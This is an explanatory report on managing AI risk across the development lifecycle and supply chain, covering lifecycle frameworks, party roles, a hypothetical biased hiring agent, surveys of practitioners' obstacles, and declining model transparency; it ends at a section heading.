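# Managing AI risk across the development lifecycle: practical obstacles and divided responsibility

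## The stages of an AI system's life and the organisations involved

AI risk management means finding out how an AI system could do harm, judging how likely and how serious the harm would be, and acting to reduce it. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines risk as a combination of the probability of an event and the size of its consequences. A mitigation is a measure that lowers either one.

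Several organisations are often involved in building and running an AI system, which makes its risks harder to manage than if one organisation did both. For example, one company trains a general-purpose model, which can be used for many tasks. A second company builds a product on that model, and a third provides the product to its own staff or customers. Together with the suppliers of data, tools and computing, these companies form an AI supply chain. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) attribute this arrangement to the large amount of computing that generative AI (AI that produces text, images and other content) requires. They describe large cloud companies supplying general capabilities, which other organisations build into products for particular sectors.

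### From purpose to withdrawal

The AI lifecycle is the series of stages from deciding what a system is for to taking it out of service. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a forum of 38 countries, sets out a widely used version in its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which is not legally binding and was last revised in 2024. The OECD says that the European Union, the Council of Europe, the United States and the United Nations are among the users of its definitions of an AI system and its lifecycle.

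In the first stage, someone decides what the system is for, whether AI suits the job, and which uses to rule out. The team then selects data, deciding whose records to include and which gaps and biases to accept. In training, the developer fits a new model to the data or adapts an existing one, and chooses which behaviours to encourage, which to suppress, and which known weaknesses to leave unfixed. Testing requires deciding what the system must get right, how often, and for which groups of people, before anyone relies on it.

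During integration, the builder turns a model into a product by connecting it to instructions, databases and other software, and decides what the system may do without a person's approval. At release, the organisation decides who gets access and with what warnings. Monitoring means choosing which failures to look for and how bad a failure must be before someone steps in. Withdrawal, the last stage, requires judging that the system's risks now outweigh its usefulness, and planning for the data it holds and the people who depend on it.

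Projects seldom go through these stages once and in order. The OECD notes that the phases often repeat, and that an organisation can decide to retire a system at any point while it is running. A team that finds a fault during monitoring may go back to the data. A company that buys in a model may start its own work at integration, after another organisation has made the decisions about data and training.

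Monitoring matters more for AI systems than for ordinary software because a model's performance can decay while its code stays the same, according to the final draft of ISO/IEC's international standard *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — AI system life cycle processes* (2023). The inputs may change, which engineers call data drift, or the right answer may change, which they call concept drift. A system that ranks CVs faces data drift if job applicants all start using chatbots to write them, and concept drift if the employer starts wanting different qualities in its staff. Machine learning decisions are also probabilistic, so even a model that passes formal testing will sometimes be wrong.

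### Where the published lifecycles differ

The OECD, NIST and the ISO/IEC committees agree on the broad order of the stages. The OECD (2024) moved closer to NIST when it told its governing council that a single list of stages, which NIST already used, was clearer than its older two-level definition and substantively the same. The choice of version makes little difference for most purposes, but the versions still differ on testing, withdrawal and purchasing.

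The OECD gives testing one phase, before release. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022) has a similar phase but adds two more, continuous validation and re-evaluation, between operation and retirement. NIST includes testing in every stage, beginning with checks on the assumptions behind the design, and recommends that the people who verify a model be different from the people who build it. The OECD also asks for ongoing risk management in each phase, but an organisation that treats its list of phases as a timetable could easily miss this and test only once.

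The OECD and ISO/IEC life cycles both end with retirement. NIST's diagram, at least in the second draft of its framework, ended with a stage for people who use the system or are affected by it. Including them is useful, but the diagram has no stage for switching the system off. In its final text, NIST partly makes up for this by saying that where risks are unacceptable, development and deployment should stop safely until the risks are under control. NIST is now revising the whole framework, according to a notice at the top of *Audience* (2023), the web edition of its chapter on who takes part.

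Purchasing is the stage that matters most for a supply chain, but it is easy to miss when "deploy" covers both the vendor's release and the customer's. After a vendor releases a product, the customer still has to choose it, buy it, set it up and put it in front of people. The Center for Inclusive Change's *AI Actors Across the AI Lifecycle*, a public comment on NIST's second draft, proposed splitting the stage. In its redrawn diagram, the developer deploys to the market, the buyer goes through procurement and then deploys in its own organisation, and further stages cover managing incidents and answering grievances. NIST's final text lists procurement as a task but does not give it a stage. ISO/IEC's draft on lifecycle processes has separate processes for acquisition and supply. The split version is more useful for anyone who buys AI because it leaves room to ask whether anybody has tested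 the product where it will run.

### The organisations and people in the chain

A model developer, also called the upstream company, trains a model. A downstream developer builds a product on a model that someone else trained. A deployer uses an AI system in its own operations or services. A user operates the system or gives it instructions. An affected person is anyone the system's output affects, whether or not they use it.

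In a hypothetical hiring case, a laboratory trains a general-purpose model, and a software vendor uses it to build an AI agent for screening candidates. An AI agent is a system that uses a model to plan and take actions with tools over several steps. This one reads applications, checks them against the vacancy and ranks the candidates. An employer runs the agent on its vacancies, and its recruiters work from the ranking. Applicants go through the screening whether or not they know about it.

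In this example, the laboratory is the model developer, the vendor is the downstream developer and the employer is the deployer. The recruiters are users and the applicants are affected persons. These roles depend on what an organisation does with a particular system, so one company can hold several at once. If the employer's own engineers had built the agent on the laboratory's model, the employer would be both downstream developer and deployer. If the laboratory used its own model to screen its own applicants, it would hold all three organisational roles. Chains can also involve more companies than this one. Reed and colleagues describe several intermediate companies adapting the same model, either one after another or in parallel.

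Lawyers, standards bodies and researchers use the same words for different parties. Under the EU's AI Act, the "provider" is the organisation that develops an AI system or a general-purpose model and puts it on the market under its own name, so the laboratory is the provider of the model and the vendor is the provider of the system. Under the Act, the employer is the "deployer". Reed and colleagues want a separate word for the company in the middle, so they call the vendor the deployer and the employer the user.

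| Role | In the hiring chain | Word in the EU's AI Act | Word in Reed and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Laboratory | Provider (of a model) | Developer |
| Downstream developer | Vendor | Provider (of a system) | Deployer |
| Deployer | Employer | Deployer | User |
| User | Recruiter | No separate term | User |
| Affected person | Applicant | Affected person | Recipient |

A contract clause requiring "the deployer" to test for bias could therefore bind either the employer or the vendor, depending on how the term is read. ISO/IEC lists "AI provider" and "AI producer" as separate roles, so its "provider" may not be the same as the EU's. NIST's "third party" depends on whose position is being described, since the vendor is a third party to the employer and the laboratory is a third party to the vendor. Anyone reading a policy or contract in this field should check the definitions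 first.

The roles matter because each gives a different view of the same system. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hospital and a retailer that use the same image-recognition model. The hospital uses it to diagnose skin cancer, and patients could be harmed if it is less accurate on darker skin. The retailer uses it to process returned stock, and could lose money to fraudsters who learn to fool it. Both control how they deploy the model but not how the developer trained it. NIST similarly notes that an organisation that develops a system often has no information about how others will use it, and that a deployer may not realise that its particular use brings risks the developer never considered.

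### Cause, duty, capability, accountability and liability

The question of who is responsible when an AI system harms someone combines several questions that can have different answers. A party causes a harm if its acts or omissions contributed to it. Responsibility, in the strict sense, is a duty to act on a risk, and a party can have that duty even if it did not create the risk. Capability is the practical power to prevent the harm, which requires both control over the system and knowledge of what could go wrong. Accountability means having to explain one's conduct to someone who can impose consequences, such as a regulator or a board of directors. Liability is a legal obligation to compensate for harm.

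Suppose the screening agent marks down people with gaps in their work history, and so rejects a well-qualified applicant who spent four years caring for a parent. The laboratory, the vendor and the employer all helped to cause this harm. The model learned to favour unbroken careers from the laboratory's training data. The vendor strengthened that bias by instructing the agent to reward "steady progression", and the employer set the agent to reject the bottom half of the ranking without a recruiter looking at the applications.

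Some of them are better able than others to prevent the next one. The vendor can rewrite its instructions in an afternoon and check the effect. The laboratory could try to train the preference out of the model, at much greater expense, but it sees none of the applications and may not know that anyone uses the model for hiring. The employer cannot change the model or the vendor's instructions, but it can stop using the agent or have recruiters read the rejected applications. The applicant can do nothing and probably never learns the reason for the rejection.

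Now suppose the contract between vendor and employer makes the employer responsible for checking that the agent treats applicants fairly. The employer can count its own rejections but cannot see how the agent arrives at them. If a regulator asks questions, the employer's head of recruitment may have to account for the decision, despite having written none of the agent's instructions. If a tribunal orders the employer to pay compensation, the money might come from the vendor, if the contract requires it to cover such losses, or from an insurer that had no part in the matter. Other contracts and other countries' laws would divide these responsibilities differently.

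Reed and colleagues observe that regulation has traditionally been based on the simpler assumption that whoever controls an activity can answer for it. For AI supply chains, they suggest looking separately at each party's contribution to the risk, its knowledge, its control and its capacity to prevent harm, while leaving the main responsibility with the regulated business that uses the AI. The OECD likewise asks each party to manage risk according to its role, the context and its ability to act. Neither approach specifies what the laboratory, the vendor and the employer should each do in practice. NIST held a workshop on handling AI incidents in May 2026, with more than 400 participants. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) ("SI" stands for "super intelligence") describes clarifying responsibilities across model developers, deployers and users as work still to be done.

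Tying an organisation's duties to its abilities is also awkward, because those abilities depend partly on its own choices. The employer in the example could not examine how the agent reached its rankings, but it could have made access for testing a condition of purchase.

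## What practitioners say stands in the way

Most of what researchers know about AI risk work inside companies comes from studies that ask the people who do it. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) brings together 161 such studies. "Responsible AI" is the industry's usual term for work on fairness, transparency, privacy, safety and similar concerns, so it overlaps heavily with risk management. *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (Gao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) focuses on downstream developers, one link in the supply chain.

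Both teams found that people in industry mostly know about the risks. Their complaints are about staff, time, knowledge and information.

### Progress since 2019

Deng and colleagues looked for peer-reviewed papers, published between 2018 and August 2025, that were based on interviews, surveys or observation of people in industry. They started from 45 papers they already knew, searched databases in computer science and other fields, and followed citations until they found no new papers. Of the resulting 161 papers, the earliest dates from 2019 and two thirds appeared in 2023 or later. Interviews were the main method in 106 papers, with 27 participants on average. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, and all nine had published papers that met the review's criteria, so they know the field well but were partly reviewing their own work.

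In the studies from 2019 to 2022, many developers had never thought of fairness or explainability as relevant to their jobs, and some believed their work raised no such issues. Testing for bias depended on whoever cared enough to do it. Papers since 2023 describe specialist roles, in-house testing procedures and internal oversight boards. Many practitioners in the early studies had never heard of the free software toolkits for measuring fairness, but many now use them and adapt them to their own products. Some companies include good evaluation documents in their staff's performance targets.

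Much of the evidence for growing awareness compares different groups of people at different times, which is a weak method. Vaast, whose study is among the 161, did better by interviewing 26 practitioners in 2020 and the same people again in 2023. They thought their field had come to take AI ethics more seriously, but this is their impression and provides little evidence of what they did.

Business leaders also report progress. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) includes a survey, run with the consultancy McKinsey, in which the share of businesses with no responsible AI policy fell from 24% in 2024 to 11% in 2025. But the average company scored only 2.3 on a four-point maturity scale, where 2 means it is still integrating its practices and 4 means they are fully in operation. The share of organisations rating their own response to AI incidents as excellent fell from 28% to 18%. Companies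 may have become worse at handling incidents, or they may have had more of them and judged themselves more honestly.

### Missing knowledge, missing support and tools that do not fit

More than 120 of the 161 papers report that practitioners lack the knowledge or training for this work, including some whose job it is. One result is that people misuse the tools they have. Kaur and colleagues found in 2020 that data scientists trusted charts they did not fully understand and used them to explain away suspicious behaviour in a model. In a 2022 study, some developers tried to remove sex bias by deleting the column for sex. This often fails because other data can reveal a person's sex. In the hiring example, long gaps in a work history could suggest motherhood. Balayn and colleagues found in 2023 that many developers ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding them, then used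 the ones they picked to argue that their model was fair.

People in different jobs also struggle to share what they know. Engineers have trouble explaining the results of a fairness audit to managers and compliance staff, while lawyers and ethicists have trouble turning a policy into something an engineer can build. Generative AI has made both problems worse. Practitioners find it hard to define a "fair" output when a system can write almost anything and it is unclear which groups the output affects.

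Lack of organisational support comes up just as often, in more than 120 papers. Companies assign their engineers to the core product first, and the people doing responsible AI work must fit into the timelines and budgets that product teams set. Managers push back when the work would cost money or delay a launch. Practitioners end up doing more than their formal jobs, which many studies link to burnout.

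IAPP's *AI Governance Profession Report* (2025) suggests that employers recognise the shortage but are doing little to end it. IAPP, a professional association for people who work on privacy and AI governance, found that 98% expected to need more staff for AI governance but only 8% of organisations were recruiting. According to IAPP, companies usually begin by giving the work to existing staff, so some of the gap may close without job advertisements. However, those staff may not be able to drop any of their other work.

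More than 100 papers report that tools and guidance are too general for the task. In a survey of over 1,000 executives in the United States and Europe, Bughin found that companies struggled to apply the guidelines published by large technology firms, mainly because the advice wasn't tied to particular stages of development. Most fairness toolkits check a finished model's outputs and offer little help with choosing the problem, labelling the data or selecting the model's inputs. They also need a lot of adapting to each sector. A bank works under fair-lending law, with its own definitions of discrimination and limits on collecting demographic data, while a hospital needs tools that take account of clinical guidelines.

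Many papers call for better-fitting tools, but only 19 of the 161 propose one for a specific application, sector or stage. Wang and colleagues, for instance, worked with ten practitioners to design Farsight, which helps people spot possible harms while prototyping a product built on a language model. Practitioners who help design a tool can at least point out where it would hinder their work.

These counts measure how widely an obstacle recurs, but not how much harm it causes or which obstacle a company should fix first. Asking practitioners about challenges also prompts them to name some. Managers give similar answers, which lends the findings some support. In Stanford HAI's survey, 59% of organisations named gaps in knowledge as an obstacle, 48% named budgets and 41% named uncertainty about regulation.

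### What downstream developers find hardest

Gao and colleagues contacted 667 people through Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and datasets, and interviewed 13 of them, along with five people from their own contacts. Each interview lasted about an hour. The researchers then turned the interview findings into survey statements and put them to 86 practitioners on Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in research. Nearly half of the 86 had only one or two years' experience with deep learning, the technique behind most current models.

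The survey asked people how far they agreed that each of eleven things was a challenge, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Obstacle | Average score (of 5) | Interviewees who raised it (of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| Too few people | 4.26 | 5 |
| Poor documentation of models and datasets | 4.26 | 4 |
| Gaps in technical knowledge | 4.21 | 3 |
| Lack of monitoring systems | 4.20 | 2 |
| Models that are hard to interpret | 4.17 | 4 |
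| Unreliable methods | 4.13 | 7 |
| Lack of benchmarks and metrics | 4.09 | 6 |
| Difficulty tracking and updating models | 4.08 | 4 |
| Vague safety policies | 4.01 | 6 |
| Too little money and time | 4.00 | 6 |
| Safety measures that reduce performance | 3.72 | 3 |

Staff shortages and poor documentation scored highest, but ten of the eleven scores lie between 4.00 and 4.26, and 86 people are too few to rank averages that close with much confidence. People also tend to agree when shown a list of plausible difficulties. The interviewees, who had to think of difficulties themselves, most often mentioned unreliable methods, such as flawed data labelling and user feedback they could not trust. Only the trade-off between safety and performance scored clearly lower, so developers seem less worried about safety work harming the product than about lacking the staff to do it.

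"Poor documentation" here means that the safety records for a model or dataset are incomplete or missing. One interviewee complained that published benchmarks often have little to do with the project. The vendor in the hiring example might find the laboratory's scores for general reasoning but nothing about ranking CVs.

However, documentation was the second least frequent of eight safety practices among the survey respondents themselves, averaging 2.93 on a four-point scale. One interviewee valued written disclaimers as a way to avoid responsibility for safety failures. Companies along the chain may well be passing on the same problem they complain about.

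Developers also did the least at the beginning, when changing course is easiest. Only five of the 18 interviewees described checking a model's ethical and robustness record, and three described examining the data, while eight relied on their model and workflow suppliers to follow good safety practice. Some of this reliance is reasonable, since a small team cannot repeat a laboratory's tests, but a supplier's reputation is weak evidence of safety in a use the supplier has never heard of.

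### What developers worry about and what goes wrong

Gao and colleagues compared developers' concerns with 874 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harms and near-harms involving AI. Two researchers labelled each case with one or more of the concerns raised in the interviews, so the shares below add up to more than 100%.

| Concern | Importance to developers (of 5) | Share of incidents |
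|---|---|---|
| Unsafe content in fine-tuning data (used to adapt a model) | 4.56 | 7.6% |
| Private data leaking from the model | 4.55 | 2.1% |
| Unsafe content in the original training data | 4.52 | 0.5% |
| Insecure handling of data and models | 4.35 | 3.1% |
| Malicious use | 4.35 | 27.7% |
| Unreliable model | 4.27 | 50.3% |
| Harmful or biased output | 4.24 | 32.4% |
| Irresponsible or unintended use | 4.21 | 30.9% |

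The three concerns that developers rated lowest account for the most incidents, while those they rated highest account for few. Developers rated irresponsible or unintended use least important, but it figured in 270 of the 874 incidents. This category includes using software outside its intended purpose and relying too heavily on its output. In a typical case, an employer automated layoffs without anyone checking the decisions.

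Part of the mismatch arises because the incident database records what outsiders can see, and outsiders rarely see training data. If a model learns a bias from bad data, the public sees a biased output, and the case counts as an output problem. The low figures for data are therefore no reason to worry less about data. Most developers (81%) called unintended use very or extremely important, so the ratings do not show that they dismissed it. The developers in the study had not necessarily built any of the systems in the database, so comparing their concerns with the public record cannot show that a given developer neglected a given risk.

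The neglect of unintended use still looks real, because developers rank it last even though outsiders can see it. A likely reason is that such use happens in someone else's organisation. A vendor can check its own dataset for problems, but it has to ask its customers to find out, for example, that an employer has started rejecting half its applicants unread. Collecting feedback from users about safety averaged 2.86 out of 4, the lowest of the eight practices, and about one respondent in eight never did it.

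15.1% of the incidents involved both an unreliable model and irresponsible use. Fixing either one might have prevented the harm in some of these cases, but different companies are usually responsible for the two fixes. The developer can make the model more reliable, and the deployer can keep a person involved.

### How risk work turns into box-ticking

Practitioners in several of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed feared that their work was becoming a form-filling exercise. Suppose the hiring vendor requires a fairness review before every release. The product team sets a launch date that leaves the reviewer two days, and it can launch even if the review finds a problem. The reviewer runs the toolkit's standard comparison of men and women, which takes an hour, but never gets round to checking how the agent treats people with gaps in their work history. The comparison looks fine,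 so the reviewer signs the form.

Interviewees in studies by Lancaster and colleagues and by Smith and colleagues described superficial bias checks and said they could have done deeper ones with more time. Companies often have nobody with the right skills. Algorithm review boards, which some researchers propose as a remedy, are still rare, and those that exist often lack clear authority or a place in the development process. Practitioners also told researchers that colleagues had moved to better-resourced work, which leaves fewer people to do the reviews.

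Legal scholars use the term "symbolic compliance" for cases where a company adopts the committees, documents and reviews that a regulator expects, but its practices and risks stay much the same. Edelman described how American employers created human resources procedures in response to anti-discrimination law. Where the law was ambiguous, courts could treat these procedures as evidence of due diligence even if the employers' practices had changed little. Waldman later found the same pattern in privacy. Deng and colleagues think it may already be starting in AI. Some of their evidence comes from finance, health care and human resources, where discrimination law has applied for years. Companies in these sectors often made fairness testing a formal requirement but rarely supplied the support or expertise to do it.

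More time and staff would help but may not be enough. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026), in *Engaged AI Governance*, studied a start-up with about ten people in development and related roles, where Jarvers was also the AI governance officer. They drew 14 requirements from the EU's AI Act and held a workshop in which the developers compared each one with their current work, suggested ways to meet it and ranked the suggestions. The developers saw some requirements as things they wanted to do anyway, others as things they already did, and the rest as administrative overhead. They prioritized requirements that helped users or their own development work, and regarded those meant for verification as box-ticking.

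This was one small company with willing managers, and its products fell outside the Act's high-risk category, so most of the duties the developers discussed did not yet apply to them. Even so, their preferences suggest a problem for supply chains, because verification records mainly serve outsiders, such as a regulator or a customer that wants to check a product before buying it. If developers elsewhere feel the same way, other companies most need the paperwork that developers take least seriously.

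Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026), in *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, question whether "obstacles" are the right way to think about the problem. They interviewed 14 people who design or govern AI systems for combating human trafficking, a field in which nearly everyone is committed to an ethical cause. They argue that people's professions and institutions shape which issues they recognise as ethical. A developer who picks out features of online escort adverts as signs of trafficking may see this as a technical choice about data. But the same features also appear in adverts for consensual sex work, so the choice affects who comes under suspicion. A reviewer with unlimited time could still miss this if nobody involved in the review knew the sector. Fourteen interviews in an unusual field cannot show how common such oversights are, but they are a reason to consider who takes part in a review as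 well as how long it lasts.

Deng and colleagues suggest that companies justify their trade-offs, record why they chose a mitigation, and show what they did about the risks they identified. This emphasis is useful for judging another organisation's risk work, where a launch that the company delayed because of a review is much stronger evidence than a file of completed forms.

### Why start-ups find it harder

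Several studies found that start-ups have more trouble securing support for this work than large technology companies do. Crockett and colleagues found in 2021 that people in small businesses understood why they should assess their models for bias, but they were also trying to keep the business alive and had no dedicated team for the job. One of Gao and colleagues' interviewees worked for a company that required staff to encrypt datasets before transferring them. Another interviewee, on a small team, relied on a verbal agreement that devices holding sensitive data would stay in the office.

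Baldwin, Ghanavati and Woersdoerfer (2025), in *Ethics Practices in AI Development*, surveyed 414 people and found a similar divide. Respondents in government and mid-sized companies reported firmer ethical frameworks than those in smaller or less structured workplaces.

Small companies can have formal governance. The start-up that Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos studied held certificates for both information security and AI management. But an AI management certificate covers the organisation's processes, while the AI Act sets requirements for each system, and getting certified had not made the developers aware of those requirements. Nor does such a certificate prove to customers that the product itself is safe.

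### Arguing for resources

Practitioners who want more staff and time have to persuade someone to pay for them. They can ask for less by choosing tools that fit into existing work and include explanations of their results. Otherwise, Deng and colleagues found, they rely mainly on three arguments.

The first argument is that responsible AI work supports long-term profit by keeping customers' trust, protecting the brand and lowering the risk of legal trouble later. Many practitioners use it with their managers, although the benefits are distant and hard to measure. Demand from a particular customer is more immediate. In two recent studies, work on explaining a model's decisions gained support once managers could see that customers wanted it.

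The third argument is regulation, which works best in companies whose legal and compliance departments already have influence. Teams can present the work as a condition of staying in business. Companies sometimes write policies and appoint people before a law takes effect because they expect scrutiny. In Stanford HAI's survey, the share of organisations reporting that regulation had no influence on their responsible AI work fell from 17% to 12% in a year. The EU's data protection law was the most common influence, at 60%.

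The objection to relying on a business case is that it justifies only the measures that are good for business. Metcalf and colleagues in 2019, and Mittal and colleagues in 2024, described organisations that adopted fairness or transparency tools largely for public relations, without addressing the underlying harms. Hadley and colleagues found companies applying ethical practices selectively, when these suited their commercial interests. Practitioners in many studies said the same about their own employers.

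The business case for managing AI risk is weakest when the people affected are not customers, as with job applicants. An employer that buys a hiring system can demand that the vendor provide rankings its recruiters understand. Applicants do not choose the vendor, so their interests matter commercially only if there is a scandal or a lawsuit. Regulation can give companies another reason to consider applicants, but a company can satisfy a vague rule with paperwork.

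The objection is a good reason not to rely on the business case alone, but the case is still worth making, because in the early studies work done without one depended on a few volunteers and seldom outlasted their enthusiasm. A team that wins a budget on commercial grounds can still spend it on protecting people who are not customers, if it has the authority. Some researchers also want practitioners to have protected ways of taking a concern outside the company when internal channels fail, but nobody has yet worked out who would support them.

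### Whom the studies leave out

Nearly all this evidence is self-reported. Only three of the 161 papers in the review used contextual inquiry to observe people at work, and only two used controlled experiments. People who agree to an interview about AI safety probably care about it more than their colleagues do, and Gao and colleagues recruited 13 of the 667 people they contacted through Hugging Face. Interviews are better for finding out what frustrates people than for showing whether a company's products have become safer.

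The samples are mostly Western. Deng and colleagues say in one place that about 80% of the papers had American participants and in another that 38% did. Only nine papers included anyone from Asia. Baldwin and colleagues reached people in 43 countries, with 43 respondents from Africa and 25 from Central and South America, but more than three quarters of those who gave a location were in North America or Europe. Stanford HAI's survey has no responses from China.

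Most of the reviewed studies are also about predictive systems, such as models that score loan applications. Deng and colleagues say it is unclear how far the findings apply to generative AI. Some probably do, since staff shortages do not depend on the type of model. The findings about tools are less likely to apply, because a fairness measure designed for yes-or-no decisions is of little use for a chatbot's conversation or an agent's sequence of actions. Gao and colleagues' study is closer to current practice, as many of their interviewees were working with language models.

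The largest gap concerns the frontier laboratories, the companies that train the most capable models. Deng and colleagues suggest that researchers study OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind next, because their speed and the stakes may create problems that other companies do not have. One outside study, *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), drew on interviews held in August and September 2025 with current and former research scientists from frontier companies, among others. The interviews covered deployment decisions and possible mitigations but focused on whether AI will automate AI research, so they cannot replace a close study of how these companies handle risk day to day.

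Across the 161 papers, researchers also gave relatively little attention to supply chains, so they documented understaffed teams within companies much better than unclear responsibility between companies.

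## Choosing the purpose, the data and the model

Before an AI system exists, someone has to decide what it is for, which data it will use and which model it will rely on. Mistakes in these decisions are expensive later. In *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) note that people often recognise the harms of machine learning only after they have happened, when they are harder and more expensive to fix.

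### Deciding what the system is for

In the hiring chain, no single organisation decides the purpose. The laboratory's terms of use rule out some purposes, and the vendor sells its agent as a way to help recruiters shortlist applicants. The employer sets the agent to reject the bottom half of applicants without anyone reading their applications, a use that neither the laboratory's nor the vendor's documents describe. A useful statement of purpose would name the decision that depends on the system, the person who makes it, the prohibited uses and what happens to someone the system misjudges. The vendor can list likely misuses because it sees what many customers do with the agent, but only the employer can say what it plans to do with it.

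Someone also has to choose what the system will predict, and this choice can do harm even if the model works as designed. An employer wants to hire people who will do the job well, but it has no record of how rejected applicants would have performed. A developer may therefore train the system on past hiring decisions, and the system learns to predict whom the company would have hired. Obermeyer and colleagues found a similar problem in American health care in 2019. A widely used algorithm predicted patients' future costs as a stand-in for how ill they were. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm gave Black patients lower priority for extra care, and more accurate cost predictions would not have fixed this.

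Fairness toolkits are little help with these choices because they measure models or data, and at this stage there is no model and often no data. Whether an employer should rank applicants by how long they are likely to stay also depends partly on what the employer owes them, which no metric can determine.

However, this gap is not necessarily the one practitioners feel most. *Trustworthy AI in practice* (Baldassarre, Gigante and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 23 practitioners and interviewed another 11. Most of the interviewees said they lacked tools for the late stages of development and practical guidelines for every stage. Practitioners may rarely notice that they lack a tool for work they seldom do.

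Safety engineers have methods they can use before a product is finished. Rismani and colleagues asked 30 people who work on social and ethical risks at six companies for their first impressions of two such methods. In one, failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team lists what a system has to do and how each function could fail. It scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiplies the three scores. The hiring agent's penalty for career gaps would score 504 out of a possible 1,000 if the team rated it 7 for severity, 8 for likelihood and 9 for difficulty of detection. The resulting ranking can be misleading, because a catastrophic failure that is rare and easy to spot (10 × 2 × 2 = 40) scores lower than a frequent nuisance that is harder to spot (3 × 6 × 6 = 108).

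System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) begins by identifying the people with a stake in the system and what they could lose. The team maps who controls what and what feedback they receive, then looks for actions that would be unsafe if done wrongly, at the wrong time or not at all. A map of the hiring agent would show that the employer rejects applicants but gets no feedback on whether any of them were good. FMEA could easily miss this problem because no component has failed, so STPA is the better choice for thinking about misuse.

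The interviewees thought both methods could bring useful structure to their work, but expected trouble fitting them into a fast-moving industry. They were reacting to a description of the methods, so the study cannot show that either one prevents harm.

### Labels, privacy and missing demographic data

People label much training data by hand, and companies often outsource this work. Suppose the hiring vendor pays an outside firm to mark 20,000 old applications as strong or weak. The labellers get a page of instructions, an hourly target and a supervisor whose main concern is speed. One labeller notices that the instructions treat every career gap as a weakness. Her supervisor did not write them, and she cannot contact the vendor's engineers, so she follows them. The engineers later find that the labellers agree with one another and take this as a sign of quality, but it may show only that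 everyone followed the same bad instruction.

The vendor could fix this cheaply by letting labellers flag applications that the instructions do not fit, and having an engineer read the flags before the work continues. A company that buys a general-purpose model is much less likely to learn how the labelling went. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that all ten companies in the index's first edition in 2023 were opaque about the human labour behind their data. The following year, several participating companies said they used no such labour.

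Privacy is another early decision about data, and developers disagree on which privacy risks are most urgent. In *We are not Future-ready*, Klymenko, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 AI developers in Europe and asked them to rank five categories of risk. The rankings varied widely and depended on factors such as recent privacy scandals. Without an agreed ranking, a team's priorities will depend on who its members are. Most of the developers knew about the available mitigations, but few used any beyond a handful such as anonymisation. Gao and colleagues similarly found that developers rate data problems as very important but do little to examine their data.

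Privacy law can also hinder testing for bias. Checking whether the agent rejects one ethnic group more often than another requires knowing the applicants' ethnicity. EU data protection law generally forbids organisations to process data on ethnicity, health, religion or sexual orientation unless an exception applies. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, has an exception for finding and correcting bias in high-risk systems, but only where other data, including synthetic data, would not be adequate. American lenders generally may not ask applicants about their race or sex, with exceptions such as mortgages.

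A common workaround is to guess people's groups from their names and addresses, but wrong guesses hide bias. Suppose an employer shortlists 30% of one group and 20% of another, the groups are the same size, and the guesses are wrong for a quarter of each. The tester will see rates of 27.5% and 22.5%, a gap half the true size. A rule of thumb in hiring flags any group whose rate is less than four fifths of the highest group's. The true ratio is 0.67 (20 ÷ 30), which should be flagged, but the tester calculates 0.82 (22.5 ÷ 27.5) and misses the problem.

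Asking applicants to volunteer the information avoids guessing, but the people who answer may differ from those who don't. The vendor can also submit pairs of invented applications that differ only in a name or a career gap. This needs no personal data and isolates the effect of one detail, but it cannot show how the agent treats real applicants.

### What model developers publish

A company choosing a model to build on needs to know what the developer trained it on, how it performs on tasks like the company's own, and where it fails. The company also needs to know what the licence allows, what happens to the data it sends to the model, and how long the version it tested will stay available. Companies usually look in the model card, a document in which the developer states the model's intended uses, test results and limits.

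Developers publish less of this than they used to. The latest edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, from December 2025, gives 13 companies a score out of 100 for what they disclose about their flagship models. The average was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024 and close to 2023's 37. Part of the fall may come from new criteria, since Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that this was the first edition to revise the original ones. But Wan and colleagues also found companies withholding information they had once published. AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

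| Group | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Top | IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Middle | Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Bottom | Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, so a company can disclose far more than most do and stay in business. Effort also affects the scores. Companies that wrote their own transparency reports scored considerably higher than the six whose reports the researchers had to compile.

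The companies said least about training data, computing power, how people use their models and what effects the models have. They said more about test results, but often didn't describe their methods in enough detail for an outsider to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions. This is a serious omission for a buyer, because a model trained on the test questions will score higher than its ability warrants.

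Downloadable models are not necessarily better documented. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential developers of such models, averaged 30. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports an analysis of sixteen notable open releases, none of which supplied the training data information that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

The index is a useful guide to companies' disclosure habits but a poor source of facts about the models now on sale. It scored models including OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*, and all three companies have since replaced them. It also measures only disclosure, so a company could score well by thoroughly describing a dangerous model.

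### How licences and model cards change as models are copied

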